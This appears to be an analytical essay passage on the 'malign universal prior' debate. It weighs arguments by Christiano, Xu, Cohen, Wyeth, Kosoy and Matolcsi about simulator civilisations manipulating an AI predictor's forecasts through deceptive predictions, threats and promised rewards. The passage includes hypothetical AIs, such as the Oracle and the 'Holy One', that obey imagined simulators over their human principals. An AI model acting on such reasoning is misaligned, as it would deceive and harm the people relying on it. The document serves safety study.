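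The civilisation then works out its physics completely, which Christiano thinks humans will probably do within the next billion years. It writes its laws down in every formal language it can devise, and in some of them the laws are very short. Anyone who defines a universal prior with one of those languages gives noticeable weight to programs that contain this civilisation. In a later example of Christiano's, the civilisation discovers that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. It has also simulated vast numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million of them uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. The civilisation still has no proof that anybody is using such a prior, but it knows whom it could influence if somebody is.

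Next, the civilisation looks for the shortest instructions somebody could use to read bits out of its world. In a grid world like the Game of Life that starts from one live cell, that cell's position is a good candidate for where to read. Christiano also suggests the most energetic events in the world's history, or patterns made of star-sized clumps of matter. If the civilisation writes the same message in a thousand places that are equally hard to specify, it saves about ten bits, because a pointer to any of them works.

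In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu raises the problem that a civilisation arrives too late to control the places that are simplest to specify. A pointer that reads the central cell from the first step will have printed many bits before life begins. But the camera also appears late, so a pointer to it needs a starting time too. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a late starting time can take few bits to specify. A pointer could also begin reading when some pattern that never arises naturally first appears. Xu also considers places that change too fast for a civilisation to compute each bit as it is due, and replies that it could prepare the whole message beforehand and broadcast it quickly. A machine that fast might still be physically impossible, in which case the civilisation would have to use the next simplest place.

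### Copying the camera and departing from it

Nothing passes between the two worlds, so the civilisation has to calculate what the camera would record. It simulates other worlds, looks for people who are about to make an important decision with the universal prior, and copies out the data they have collected. It will find many such data sets, and it can write a different one in each of a thousand places. The pointer then needs about ten more bits to select one of them. When the outer agent conditions on its camera's bits, it keeps only the programs whose output matches those bits exactly.

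Reproducing the camera's data could take a lot of computation, because the data may depend on historical accidents that only a very exact simulation would reproduce. Christiano concedes that this difficulty might make the universal prior harmless when somebody conditions it on real data. He adds that the difficulty doesn't protect an agent that can only reason about the prior, because such an agent is no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulated history is exact.

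The civilisation matches the camera until a decision comes up that it cares about. Suppose the people are choosing which of two machines to build and want to know what the camera would show afterwards. The civilisation wants the first machine to exist, so it writes pictures of that machine working well and the second exploding. The people build the first machine. The outer agent eliminates the civilisation's program when the real pictures differ from the forecast, but by then the machine is running.

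A set-up in Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* would give the civilisation much longer to influence people's actions. People ask a predictor for the bits that a human in a sealed room will produce after a year of thought, and they want to use the answer immediately. The predictor receives the true bits only when the year is over, so a false forecast could guide their actions until then.

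Christiano suspects that some civilisations would always predict accurately, but he expects most to have an agenda.

### The bits on each side

The rival to the civilisation's program is the intended hypothesis, which consists of the laws of the camera's own world and a pointer to the camera. Both programs have predicted every bit correctly up to the decision, so the ratio of their weights depends only on their lengths. An example:

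| | Intended hypothesis | Civilisation's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Pointer | 1,000 bits | 600 bits |
| One civilisation in 1,000 tries this | none | 10 bits |
| This camera's data, out of a million data sets | none | 20 bits |
| Total | 1,100 bits | 730 bits |

Christiano uses 1,000 and 600 bits as illustrations, and one in a thousand is his example of the chance that a civilisation adopts a strange strategy. The other figures are included to complete the calculation. With these numbers, the civilisation's hypothesis has 2^370 times the weight of the intended one. If only one civilisation in a billion tried, the ratio would fall only to 2^350. The result depends almost entirely on the 400-bit difference between the pointers, which nobody has measured.

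Christiano expects a large difference because nobody designed the camera to be easy to find from the laws of physics. In his example, our physics turns out to be the Game of Life, and the camera's data is stored as magnetised patches on a hard drive, each a complicated arrangement of cells moving through the grid. A program that reads the data has to find the drive, follow it and decode it. A civilisation that knows the laws could, with a great deal of engineering, write the same data into a single cell over successive steps. He admits that the camera has some advantage because it comes earlier in history, when less is going on and an interesting object is easier to single out, but he thinks this effect is small.

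### The anthropic update

The intended hypothesis points to the camera as it would to any other object, so it gains nothing when somebody uses the camera's data to make an important decision. The civilisation does gain, because it copies only data used in that way. Christiano calls this saving the anthropic update. "Anthropic" usually describes reasoning from one's own position as an observer.

Suppose there are 2^60 equally obscure sensors, and one in 2^50 supplies the data for an important decision that somebody makes with a universal prior. An honest pointer needs 60 bits to select one sensor. The civilisation considers only the 1,024 sensors that supply data for such decisions, so selecting one of their data sets takes 10 bits, which is 50 fewer.

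Xu estimates the real saving at 30 to 40 bits, assuming that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that strongly favours a given civilisation, and that one decision in a thousand is important. He is unsure of the first figure and offers the second as a conservative guess. He also notes that people could reduce the saving by basing their choice of universal machine on precise historical accidents. If those accidents are hard to simulate, no civilisation would know whether it was one of those favoured.

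Christiano supports the update with an argument about averages. Let q be the distribution of data sets behind important decisions, and suppose that civilisations write strings in proportion to q. When forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, none can have a higher expected score than q on data drawn from q. So, averaged over all these decisions, the evidence tends to favour the civilisations. They predict badly in worlds where nobody uses the prior, but they lose nothing they care about there. But we can infer little about any single camera from this average, because the intended hypothesis for that camera also predicts all of its data.

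An honest program could make the same saving if it contained a definition of "data that somebody is using, with this prior, to decide something important". Christiano thinks this definition would be long, because a universal prior is usually awkward to describe in its own language. He expects the description to take far more bits than describing a simple world with life in it. A civilisation that wants influence works out the definition for itself, so the definition adds no bits to the description of its world.

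### Xu's estimates

Xu's figure for a Game of Life world is 16 bytes (128 bits), and his range is 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits). He counts the shortest program for the game, at 6 bytes, because a civilisation can concentrate on the people whose machines make its own world simple, which is the anthropic update again. For someone whose machine needs the 96-byte version, the total would be 90 bytes (720 bits) higher.

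The starting pattern gets 8 bytes because Xu guesses that an eight-by-eight square of cells could hold one that leads to intelligent life. He mentions that the smallest pattern known to grow forever has ten live cells, and that a pattern of twelve cells copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game, though neither comes close to intelligence. Christiano estimates something slightly different, the civilisations' share of the mixture once it is predicting anything interesting. He finds it plausible that this share exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, which is 20 to 30 bits. Because these guesses differ so much, the 16 bytes mainly show that the number could be small.

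Xu compares them with the data the outer agent has conditioned on. That data must reveal that somebody is using a particular version of the universal prior to make an important decision, which he thinks takes at least a megabyte. He concludes that any program that still fits the data is at least a million bytes long, so a civilisation's program can use nearly all of that length for details that make its inhabitants care about this decision. He acknowledges that he may be reasoning in the wrong order.

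The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program can be much shorter than the data it prints. The intended hypothesis in the table is 1,100 bits long, and it could print a megabyte of camera footage if the laws of physics determined the footage. If the footage instead contained a million truly random bytes, both programs would have to include them. In either case, the lead of the civilisation's program is the difference in length between two short descriptions, which cannot be calculated from the size of the data. A reviewer of Xu's post asked how many civilisations exist in programs below one length, and how many people who make decisions with the universal prior exist in programs below another. The reviewer found no attempt at this count in any of the counterarguments Xu discusses.

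### Whether the civilisation can know where to write

About five years after Christiano's argument, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen objected that the civilisation cannot know which place in its world affects the predictions. In his version of the universal prior, a Turing machine runs the simulated world on its work tapes and prints its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants can never observe what the machine prints. For each machine that prints a 1 under some condition, an equally long machine prints a 0 under the same condition. Cohen considers a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could be "print 0", "print 1" or "print nothing". Inhabitants who knew everything else about the machine would still face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of ignorance, which no amount of intelligence would reduce.

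Cohen adds that conspicuous places are the worst ones for the inhabitants to choose. They can influence somebody only if their world has a large weight after the data is observed, so it must be one of the simplest worlds that produce such data. If the data came from a simple region, a simpler world would probably have produced it too. They should therefore expect the output to reflect the most complicated parts of their world, which are hard to change and which other inhabitants care about. Cohen says that in their position he could do little more than make his world work the way he wanted any watchers to believe worlds work. He would try to show that virtue is rewarded and that nuclear waste is cheap to store.

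Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't need to know which program is "theirs". The same civilisation exists in every program that combines its universe's laws with some pointer, and it wants the pointers that print its message to have as much weight as possible. He agrees that the civilisation can't tell 0 from 1 on the output tape, but the maker of the camera couldn't either, so both hypotheses need one extra bit.

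His best reply is an example in which the camera has produced data x so far and the civilisation wants the outer agent to expect a 1 next. It sends out x followed by a 1 as a series of very energetic photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round reverses every bit of x as well as the final 1, so the outer agent has already ruled it out. Every program that reads the photons and prints x also prints a 1 afterwards. A wrong guess about the channel therefore wastes effort but never sends the opposite message. This seems to answer the claim that the inhabitants have no control over the output, though it leaves open how much weight they can control. Cohen later withdrew the description of their ignorance as total. He agreed that writing a particular string of a thousand bits somewhere would make it more likely to appear in the output,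 but still thought the inhabitants would have very little control.

They also disagreed about the risk to the civilisation. Cohen expected most inhabitants to oppose any departure from the true data, because they would believe that their world would stop running as soon as its output failed to match. Christiano answered that nobody is running all these programs. He was describing people who reason about the universal prior without computing it, so the civilisation exists only in their imagination and there is no simulation to stop.

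### The savings and their costs

Cohen's other objection concerns the anthropic update. A civilisation that makes the saving must first arise, guess the channel, decide to copy important data and decide to depart from it later, and every step at which it might have done something else adds bits. A program could instead search for important data directly, with no civilisation involved, and go on predicting honestly. Pressed for numbers, Cohen gave these:

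| | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| A civilisation arises | 18 bits |
| The program has not yet begun to print | 18 bits |
| The civilisation guesses the channel correctly | 25 bits (at first 40) |
| It decides to copy data behind important decisions | 15 bits |
| It decides to depart from them | 5 bits |
| Total for the civilisation | 81 bits |
| Direct search for important data | 30 bits |

If this is right, the direct search has about 2^51 times the weight of the civilisation. But Cohen gave the direct search a range of 18 to 100 bits, which includes his total for the civilisation, and he saw only a 50% chance that his estimate would still fall in that range after another hour's thought.

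Christiano was surprised by the last 20 bits of the civilisation's total, which imply that only one civilisation in a million would try, but he called the figure "not totally indefensible". His main reply concerned the first three rows. If a program can search many worlds for important data, another program can search them for something easier to recognise, such as the most frequent message or the strangest object. A civilisation could then produce the message or object that this search would find. He thought that every direct search would have a simpler counterpart like this. Cohen agreed that such a search would save bits, but his preliminary view was that the two searches would differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

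The exchange ended with Christiano still confident of a wide margin. Neither of them had written either program, and a difference of a few dozen bits seems hard to settle without doing so. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth points out that the universal prior does not account for the predictor itself running on a computer inside the world it predicts. He thinks this mistake could leave an opening for an acausal attack, so he gives Christiano's argument some credence, but he still has many reservations.

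### Rival civilisations

Even if civilisations do win the contest, they will want different things, so their efforts may cancel out, which is again the objection that Xu discusses. If they expected this, they might make no effort at all.

If they do push, cancelling out does not restore the outer agent's honest forecast. Suppose the civilisations together have a million times the weight of the intended hypothesis, and half of them predict that the next bit is a 1 while half predict a 0. The outer agent gives each bit a probability of one half, whatever the intended hypothesis predicts. When the true bit arrives, half of the civilisations survive, and they still outweigh the intended hypothesis by 500,000 to one. Christiano makes the related point that competition may make manipulation unprofitable for newcomers, but only once the manipulators already have most of the weight.

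The cancellation also has to be nearly exact. A civilisation whose program is ten bits shorter than a rival's has about a thousand times the weight. If a hundred civilisations had equal weight, they could still take turns as Xu proposes, each acting with 1 per cent probability.

The civilisations cannot take turns by tossing ordinary coins, because the mixture includes a hypothesis for every outcome of a toss. All hundred would still be present, each at a hundredth of its weight, and they would balance as before. Each civilisation instead needs a fixed calculation that turns the details of a decision into a result that only looks random. Those that lose the draw must write nothing, since honest forecasts from the other 99 would outweigh the winner's. If the hundred calculations are independent, no civilisation acts on about 37 per cent of decisions, exactly one acts on another 37 per cent,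 and two or more collide on the remaining 26 per cent. A shared calculation that picked one winner each time would avoid this waste, but the civilisations would have to settle on the same one without communicating.

A lone civilisation, by contrast, can save resources by deciding at random whether to act. If it outweighs the intended hypothesis by a million to one and acts with a probability of 1 per cent, its odds fall to 10,000 to one and it still has 99.99 per cent of the weight. Cohen objected that a person who finds a $100 pair of shoes too expensive gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1 per cent, because the chance of getting the shoes falls as much as the expected expense. Christiano replied that influence over a forecast, unlike the chance of getting the shoes, hardly falls until the civilisation has lost most of its lead.

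Xu's other suggestion is that the civilisations bargain. Suppose two civilisations of equal weight care about two decisions. The first values getting its way on decision A at 10 and on decision B at 1, and the reverse is true for the second. If both try to influence both decisions, each has an even chance of getting its way on each decision, for an expected value of 5.5. If each tries to influence only the decision it values more, both get 10. They live in different worlds and can only predict each other, so this is acausal trade, like that between the forester and the librarian.

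The bargain between civilisations faces the same difficulty. A civilisation that judges its actions only by what they cause will push on both decisions, because pushing on the less important one improves its prospects whatever the other civilisation does. Xu assumes that the civilisations would keep the bargain for the reasons behind functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding for every reasoner that uses the same procedure. Christiano expects civilisations to strike such bargains early in their history and to use their joint influence for compromise values, though he describes his confidence in this kind of coordination as a minority view. If he is right, the outer agent is worse off, because cooperating civilisations can steer it, while competing ones would only make its forecast useless.

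### Partner or target

The civilisations in that bargain trade with each other, dividing control over the outer agent's decisions. The outer agent has agreed to nothing. It receives accurate forecasts, which the intended hypothesis would have given it anyway, until the decision that matters. It then receives a false forecast, which it would not have acted on had it understood where the forecast came from. By the test used for the string model, this is deception and the outer agent is its target. A civilisation that always forecasts truthfully does the outer agent no harm, but it does not trade with it either.

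The civilisation still needs acausal reasoning to have a motive, because nothing it writes can cause an event in the camera's world. It can gain only if its decision to write is correlated with what people elsewhere conclude when they reason about the universal prior. Christiano expects many readers to dispute this point. He accepts that if few civilisations reason this way, their weight falls accordingly, and that if none do, the argument fails. But he also suggests that people who want to understand the prior might simulate a civilisation's early history to see whether it commits itself to manipulating forecasts. A commitment made inside that simulation would causally affect their conclusions, so even a civilisation that considers only the causal effects of its actions could have a reason to make one.

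The independence assumption fails differently here than in the string model, because the forecast itself depends on who will read it and what they will do. The outer agent's choice between the two machines need not shift any weight, since the civilisation's program doesn't have to assign a probability to that choice. But if people stopped using the universal prior for important decisions, the civilisation would have no reason to write anything. Xu imagines that people in every world might work this out, so that nobody trusts the prior and nobody tries to manipulate it. He thinks this would break down if people in some world had so much computing power that they began using a close approximation of the prior as soon as they thought of the idea.

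The power to stop using the prior is also the only thing the outer agent could trade. Xu mentions Christiano's proposal that a desperate humanity use the universal prior to construct the goals that will govern the entire future. Civilisations would certainly compete to influence such a large decision, and the resulting goals would probably reflect the values of some simulated world. Xu adds that if acausal trade works, the goals might also include some fraction of human values. People who knowingly took this gamble would be offering the civilisations a future they could otherwise withhold. A civilisation that expected people to refuse unless they kept a share of that future would have a reason to leave them one.

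## A simulator that promises rewards to a simulated agent

The civilisation in Christiano's argument copies a camera's data and then adds false pictures, so it can influence people only through the forecasts they read. A civilisation that simulates the whole world around the camera can also react to what people do. It rewards or punishes a simulated decision-maker's choices through what happens next in the simulation. A decision-maker outside the simulation who has the same memories can't tell whether it is simulated, so it may obey the simulators in the hope of a reward that only its simulated copies can receive.

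In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth calls the two worlds Predictoria and Adversaria. Predictoria contains the outer agent. Adversaria is a simple computable world where life has evolved and formed a civilisation that wants to influence other worlds. This civilisation simulates many simple worlds from the viewpoint of their important decision-makers and interferes in the simulations just after the decisions are made.

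Suppose the outer agent has money for either a hospital or a giant statue, and the simulators want statues in as many worlds as possible. In their simulations of Predictoria, they reward every copy of the agent that builds the statue. The agent would rather have the hospital, but it also wants the reward. Its choice depends largely on how much weight its prior gives to being one of the copies.

### Laws, starting conditions and pointers

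Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory. Dai assumes that both worlds are deterministic, that they have the same laws of physics, and that they differ only in how they start. The civilisation in Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. Each is a full-scale physical replica with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The shortest programs for the original and for one replica then have these parts, where the bar means "given":

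- Original: K(laws) + K(start of Predictoria | laws) + K(pointer to the planet | laws and start)
- Replica: K(laws) + K(start of Adversaria | laws) + K(pointer to the replica | laws and start)

The first terms are identical. The second terms should be similar, since neither world needs an especially complicated beginning. The replicas, the nanobots and the plan behind them need no extra description, because they all arise from running Adversaria's laws forward. If the two pointers are also about equally long, each replica has about the same weight as the original, and Dai concludes that the trillion replicas together far outweigh it.

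Wyeth disagrees with Dai about the factor of a trillion. In a reply to a commenter, he says that a civilisation with a trillion simulations certainly doesn't get a trillion times the weight of a civilisation with one. Who is right depends on how the pointers work. Suppose each universe has 2^200 places where a planet could be, and a pointer is a 200-bit address. The original has one address, so its weight is 2^(−200), leaving out the bits that specify the laws and the initial state. The replicas have about 2^40 addresses and a total weight of about 2^(−160), which in this case is about a trillion times the original's weight, as Dai says.

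Now suppose that a 100-bit description also picks out the original, such as "the planet where somebody first bases an important decision on a universal prior". In Adversaria, the same description fits every replica, and the program needs another 40 bits to choose among them. Each replica has a weight of 2^(−140), and together they have 2^(−100), the same as the original, so the simulators gain nothing from the extra replicas. Short programs dominate the mixture, so this second calculation applies whenever a description is much shorter than an address, which seems likely for a planet with such an unusual inhabitant.

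Dai's argument also depends on civilisations like Predictoria's turning into simulators fairly often. If one in a thousand does, the simulators lose ten bits. Dai expects the number of simulations to more than make up for this, but it can't if it cancels out.

One commenter on Wyeth's post asks whether the simulators could live in Predictoria's own future. Such simulators could find records of the agent's observations and replay them without searching other worlds. A program for this scenario has the same laws and starting conditions as the honest program, so only the pointers differ.

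If the simulators live in another world, Wyeth thinks the question is whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to specify than the honest pointer to a planet with a predictor on it. He once thought the simulators saved no bits on locating the planet, because they had to specify it too. He changed his mind because they simulate only decision-makers, whereas an honest pointer also has to rule out places such as the inside of a star. This is the same advantage as Christiano's anthropic update. Wyeth isn't sure which side needs fewer bits, but he argues that the simulators can't need many more, because a program can define "intelligence" briefly in a world full of intelligent life.

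### Why interventions must become rare

A program that places the outer agent in a simulation must also specify when the simulators interfere. Wyeth groups the programs that differ only in this timing into a single hypothesis, in which the physics is fixed and an intervention comes at an unknown time. He expects interventions at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. Such moments become rare as time passes because there are few short descriptions. Only 2,047 bit strings have ten or fewer bits, so at most 2,047 moments can have descriptions that short. Thirty-four years contain about a billion seconds, so fewer than one in 500,000 of those seconds can have such a description.

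Wyeth considers it clear that the agent in Predictoria eventually learns it isn't in this kind of simulation, because it passes one pivotal moment after another without seeing an intervention. But he doesn't think this solves the problem. Description lengths grow very slowly with time, so fear of the simulators could influence the agent for many years, particularly around important decisions.

Dai had anticipated part of this. Simulators can stop a simulation some time after interfering in it and use the freed computing power to start another from an untouched copy. The new simulation has had no interventions either, so the agent's uneventful past isn't evidence against being in it.

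Restarting can delay the decline but can't prevent it, because the simulators' hypotheses have a finite total weight, which has to cover every moment at which they might interfere. Suppose this total is 2^40 times the weight of the original and is spread evenly over a million moments. At each of those moments, the simulations about to change outweigh the original by about a million to one. If the same total is spread over 2^60 moments, the ratio at each is about one to a million, and the agent has much less to fear from any single decision. Dai may therefore be right about the first few thousand years and Wyeth about the long run.

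### What Adversaria needs

Wyeth lists six requirements for Adversaria. Its program must be short. Intelligent life must evolve there rather than be specified in the program, because a program that contained a definition of intelligence could use it to point straight at the predictor in Predictoria. Intelligent life must also evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth credits this point to the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. A pointer could avoid naming a time by starting to read "when intelligent life appears", but it would then need a definition of intelligence. A very late time might still work if it had a short description, as Xu suggested for Christiano's civilisation.

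The inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They need a lot of computing power and may have to coordinate with simulators in other worlds.

Predictoria has to meet conditions too. It must be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. The outer agent must also be able to work out what the simulators want, though it can do this only approximately. Wyeth concludes that even if both sets of conditions hold, Adversaria has no drastic lead at the start and loses weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

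A commenter is less reassured and suggests that most of the demands on Adversaria reduce to a single condition. Somewhere there must be a civilisation that the outer agent's prior overrates by a factor of ten or more, and that controls about as many resources as the agent after adjusting for its prior probability. That sounds easier to satisfy than six separate conditions, though the commenter doesn't show that the reduction works.

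### The summoned Holy One

Vanessa Kosoy thinks the danger has little to do with Solomonoff's prior in particular. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she tells a story about an agent who wakes inside a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards have summoned her. They call her the Holy One and beg her to save their world from creatures about to break into it. She finds that she strongly wants to help whoever summoned her, and she soon understands the world's physics well enough to save it.

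She still doesn't know why she is the Holy One and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a random clump of seawater, because the laws of physics don't explain it. She therefore develops a science she calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. From it she learns that many civilisations would simulate a being in exactly her position and record the simulation in a place that a short pointer could specify. She concludes that these civilisations are her real summoners and sets out to serve them.

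The wizards' world is simple, and ordinary physics explains its laws at least as well as the simulation hypothesis does. The hypothesis's only advantage is that it explains who she is. Kosoy says that any agent is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to do metacosmology. Such an agent is at risk even if it doesn't run any of the simulators' worlds.

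A commenter objected that no argument about simulators would persuade him to stab his family. He thought that vivid, concrete motives would override abstract ones, and he couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any such argument. Kosoy asked him to suppose he was highly confident that his family would go to heaven if he stabbed them and to hell if he didn't. She pointed out that surgeons already cut people open to help them. The commenter then suggested that an agent with conflicting motives should stop and ask a human. Kosoy replied that an agent that stopped at every small conflict would never act. She added that if it tolerated some conflict, the simulators' hypotheses would still outweigh the true one, because they explain so many more bits.

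He also asked whether Kosoy would believe the simulators' story if she studied metacosmology long enough. If so, he argued, she seemed to be on their side, and if not, a clever machine shouldn't believe it either. She answered that how convincing the story is depends on who hears it. Simulators have a reason to copy the Holy One but hardly any to copy a milkmaid, so the same argument should convince a milkmaid much less. An agent and the people it works for can therefore reason equally well and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation.

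### A simpler argument about simulations

David Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines that humanity has built an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Aliens are demanding territory, and people ask the Oracle whether, in ten years, their president will approve of the outcome if they fight, and if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war and be glad to have fought.

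The Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation. Simulating only an Oracle and its observations takes little computation, so there could be millions of simulations for each real decision of this kind. The Oracle thinks their most likely purpose is to influence real Oracles. It then estimates what the simulators want and concludes that the aliens' values are more common across the universe than humanity's. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a president who approves if humanity gives in and disapproves if humanity fights, so it advises people to give in.

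Matolcsi says the Solomonoff version has the same structure as his own. His simulators live in a universe large enough to make computing power abundant, and they succeed by running many simulations. In the Solomonoff version, the simulators live in a universe with a short description and might run only one simulation, at a location that a short program can specify. He thinks a universal prior becomes necessary only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many simulated Oracles and infinitely many real ones, so the Oracle would need some other way to weight them. He finds it odd to weight moments by how easily a program can point to them. Under that weighting, for example, people near the hottest object in the known universe would count for more because they are easier to locate.

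The simpler version avoids several disputed questions. For example, it doesn't depend on whether a tiny program can produce intelligent life, because the simulators might live in a universe much like ours. But the two versions can give different results, because the simpler one counts a million simulations against one real Oracle, while under the universal prior the number of simulations may cancel out, as it did with the 100-bit description. The string model also doesn't fit Matolcsi's argument, because its subagent gains weight from the agent's output without copying the agent.

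### The case that it matters little

In a 2022 post listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* index, Charlie Steiner says the universal prior is malign but "not a big deal". He had expected it not to be malign, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to manipulate them, but rough estimates changed his mind.

A person who lives for 80 years takes in about 10^16 bits through the senses. Describing the Earth electron by electron would take about 10^51 bits, so an honest program is shorter if it simulates the entire universe, which may take only a few hundred. It must then pick out one person from everybody with a similar brain in every branch of quantum history, and Steiner thinks this step takes the most bits. Listening to a Geiger counter for a few years would already add about 100 million random bits.

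The manipulators have to pick out one person from those who use a universal prior. If only one person in our universe ever uses one, they need very few bits beyond a description of the universe, and their program outweighs the honest one. If every comparable person uses one, they need as many bits as the honest program, and the forecasts are probably safe unless the person stands out, for example as the first to use the prior for a crucial decision.

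Steiner still thinks it matters little, because nobody has a device that computes the universal prior. Practical approximations give no weight to worlds that would take too much computation to simulate. An agent could reason about the simulators in general terms, but Steiner doubts it could discover what they want without running their world. When a reader suggested that beings from a simple universe would want simple things, Steiner pointed out that humans live in a simple universe too.

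The Holy One and the Oracle both estimate the simulators' wishes from statistics about civilisations, which Steiner considers very hard. Neither story shows that the estimate would be accurate. Matolcsi's partial answer is that all simulators would like the agent to hand power to an AI whose job is to find out what they want and then do it, so an agent could begin to obey before it knew the details. Even so, he agrees with Steiner and Wyeth that the argument probably has no practical importance, at least for some time.

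### Payment without conditioning

The commenter who mentioned bad acausal trades on Wyeth's post argues that simulators can also influence an agent that evaluates actions by intervention, because they can control which world it believes it is in. Suppose an alien civilisation provably promises to run trillions of simulations of the agent and to reward the copies that obey. If the agent concludes that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in these simulations, it should obey even if it considers only what its action causes, because in a simulation the action causes the reward.

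Let p be the weight of being in a simulation, R the reward there for building the statue, and c the value of the hospital that the agent gives up if it is in Predictoria. The hospital has no value in a simulation that ends soon afterwards. The agent builds the statue if

pR > (1 − p)c.

With p = 0.999, any reward above about a thousandth of c is enough. The string model had the same inequality with w in place of p, but w was tiny unless the agent counted its own output as evidence. In this model, p is large before the agent considers its options, because the simulations have already reproduced everything it has seen.

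The copy and the original follow the same decision procedure, so both hypotheses assign the same probability to the agent building the statue. Conditioning on that act therefore leaves their odds unchanged, and the two ways of evaluating it agree. Even AIXI, whose hypotheses take actions as inputs, could end up building the statue. A program for Adversaria needs instructions for feeding the agent's action into a simulation, but a program that models Predictoria directly needs similar instructions for feeding the action into Predictoria.

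Threats also work better than in the string model. If the simulators punish a refusal with a loss of D, the agent builds the statue whenever pD > (1 − p)c, under either rule. In the string model, an agent that conditioned could rule out the threatening hypothesis by refusing, because that hypothesis predicted that the agent would give in. A simulation that contains a faithful copy of the agent is compatible with either choice, so refusing doesn't rule it out.

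Doubting such reasoning gives the agent only limited protection. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that arguments about simulators are worthless, p is at most 0.05, and a reward of more than 19 times c could still persuade it. Simulators who expect this doubt can promise larger rewards.

As in the string model, the agent in Predictoria has no evidence to learn from until a reward fails to arrive, and by then it has built the statue.

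### Who gets paid

| | A copy in Adversaria | The original in Predictoria |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the statue | Receives R | Loses c and receives nothing |
| Builds the hospital | Receives nothing, or a punishment | Keeps the hospital |

The simulators want to prevent the bottom right-hand outcome. They reward the copies only because the original will do whatever the copies do, and they have no use for the simulated statues themselves. All the rewards go to the copies inside Adversaria, so the original gives up its hospital and gets nothing in its own world to make up for the loss.

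Whether the original has traded depends on what it values. The forester gains from the librarian's forests although he will never see them. An agent that cares about its copies' welfare, wherever they are, gains from their rewards in the same way, and both sides do better than if they had ignored each other. An agent that cares only about Predictoria has lost a hospital for nothing, and would have refused had it known where it was. This comparison is harder to make for the copies, since they wouldn't exist without the simulators. If the simulators use punishment instead, even an agent that cares about its copies gains nothing by obeying except sparing them harm, so this is a threat rather than a trade.

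One could also call building the statue a reasonable bet. In the string model, counting the agents showed that the odds were wrong, because the T worlds contained just as many agents who output s. If there are 999 copies for each original, the count favours building the statue, since 999 agents receive R and one loses c. But the universal prior's 99.9 per cent comes from program lengths, not from a count of agents. If the prior overrates Adversaria by ten bits, the simulators can get the statue by promising a reward about a thousand times too small, as the subagent could in the string model. In the commenter's worst case, the agent gives up most of its universe for a small share of the simulators' universe.

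The commenter describes simulation as the simplest kind of acausal trade, and the only kind open to an agent that evaluates by intervention. But only the simulators need to reason acausally, since they can't causally affect Predictoria. The outer agent responds to an incentive it believes is probably real. It might do better if, like agents with a policy of refusal, it considered how its readiness to obey affects whether anyone simulates it.

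In Matolcsi's story, the Oracle honestly reports what it expects to see. It gets no reward and has no use for one. The simulators use some computing power, and the aliens gain territory that humanity loses by relying on a forecast that is false in the real world. None of this is a trade on any reading.

### Whether the agent is right to obey

If the agent is probably in a simulation, it seems sensible for it to act accordingly. Wyeth used to hold a view like this: if a universal prior gives simulation a high probability, that is good reasoning, and people should take the possibility just as seriously. Kosoy gives an example that seems to support this. Suppose only metacosmology could explain the exact value of a physical constant, on the grounds that simulators like to simulate worlds with that value. She asks whether reasoning about the simulators would then be completely rational. It would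 at least resemble ordinary science, since the hypothesis would have explained a fact about the world.

The Holy One has no such evidence, only the fact that she is the Holy One, and Wyeth now doubts that a predictor should treat its own existence as so surprising. He compares the argument to one for the existence of God. Someone who thinks minds are separate from the physical world is astonished to be a mind and not a rock, and infers that a mind created the world and takes an interest in people. Someone who expects minds to arise from physical processes has much less to explain. If the universal prior has the first person's mistake built in, p is too high, and the agent is wrong to obey even though it has calculated correctly.

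Matolcsi would reject the Oracle's advice even if p were correct, because he thinks people shouldn't decide on probabilities alone. A decision in the real world can affect a large part of the universe, whereas one in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. Suppose the real decision matters a million times as much, and the chance of being in a simulation is 99.9 per cent. The real case then has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the simulated case has a weight of about 1, so people should choose as if their world were real. Similarly, Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that simulators will write a thank-you message in the sky when he finishes his post, but he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the money would be worthless if he were about to disappear.

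Christiano makes a similar distinction in the comments on Xu's post, telling Kosoy that malign hypotheses can dominate his expectations about his own experiences without dominating the things he considers morally valuable. An agent that judges policies by their effects on those things should be safe.

This defence weakens as the difference in stakes shrinks. Matolcsi notes that simulators could reward their copies in the outer universe, which might be enormous. With his million-fold difference, they would have to offer about a thousand times what a decision in a cheap simulation normally affects. If they did, the agent would have a good reason to accept, and if it cared about what they provided there, the exchange would be a trade on much better terms. An agent that maximises its own reward signal, as AIXI does, lacks this defence. It values a reward in a short simulation as much as the same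 reward in Predictoria, so obeying is correct by its own standard whenever the weights are right.

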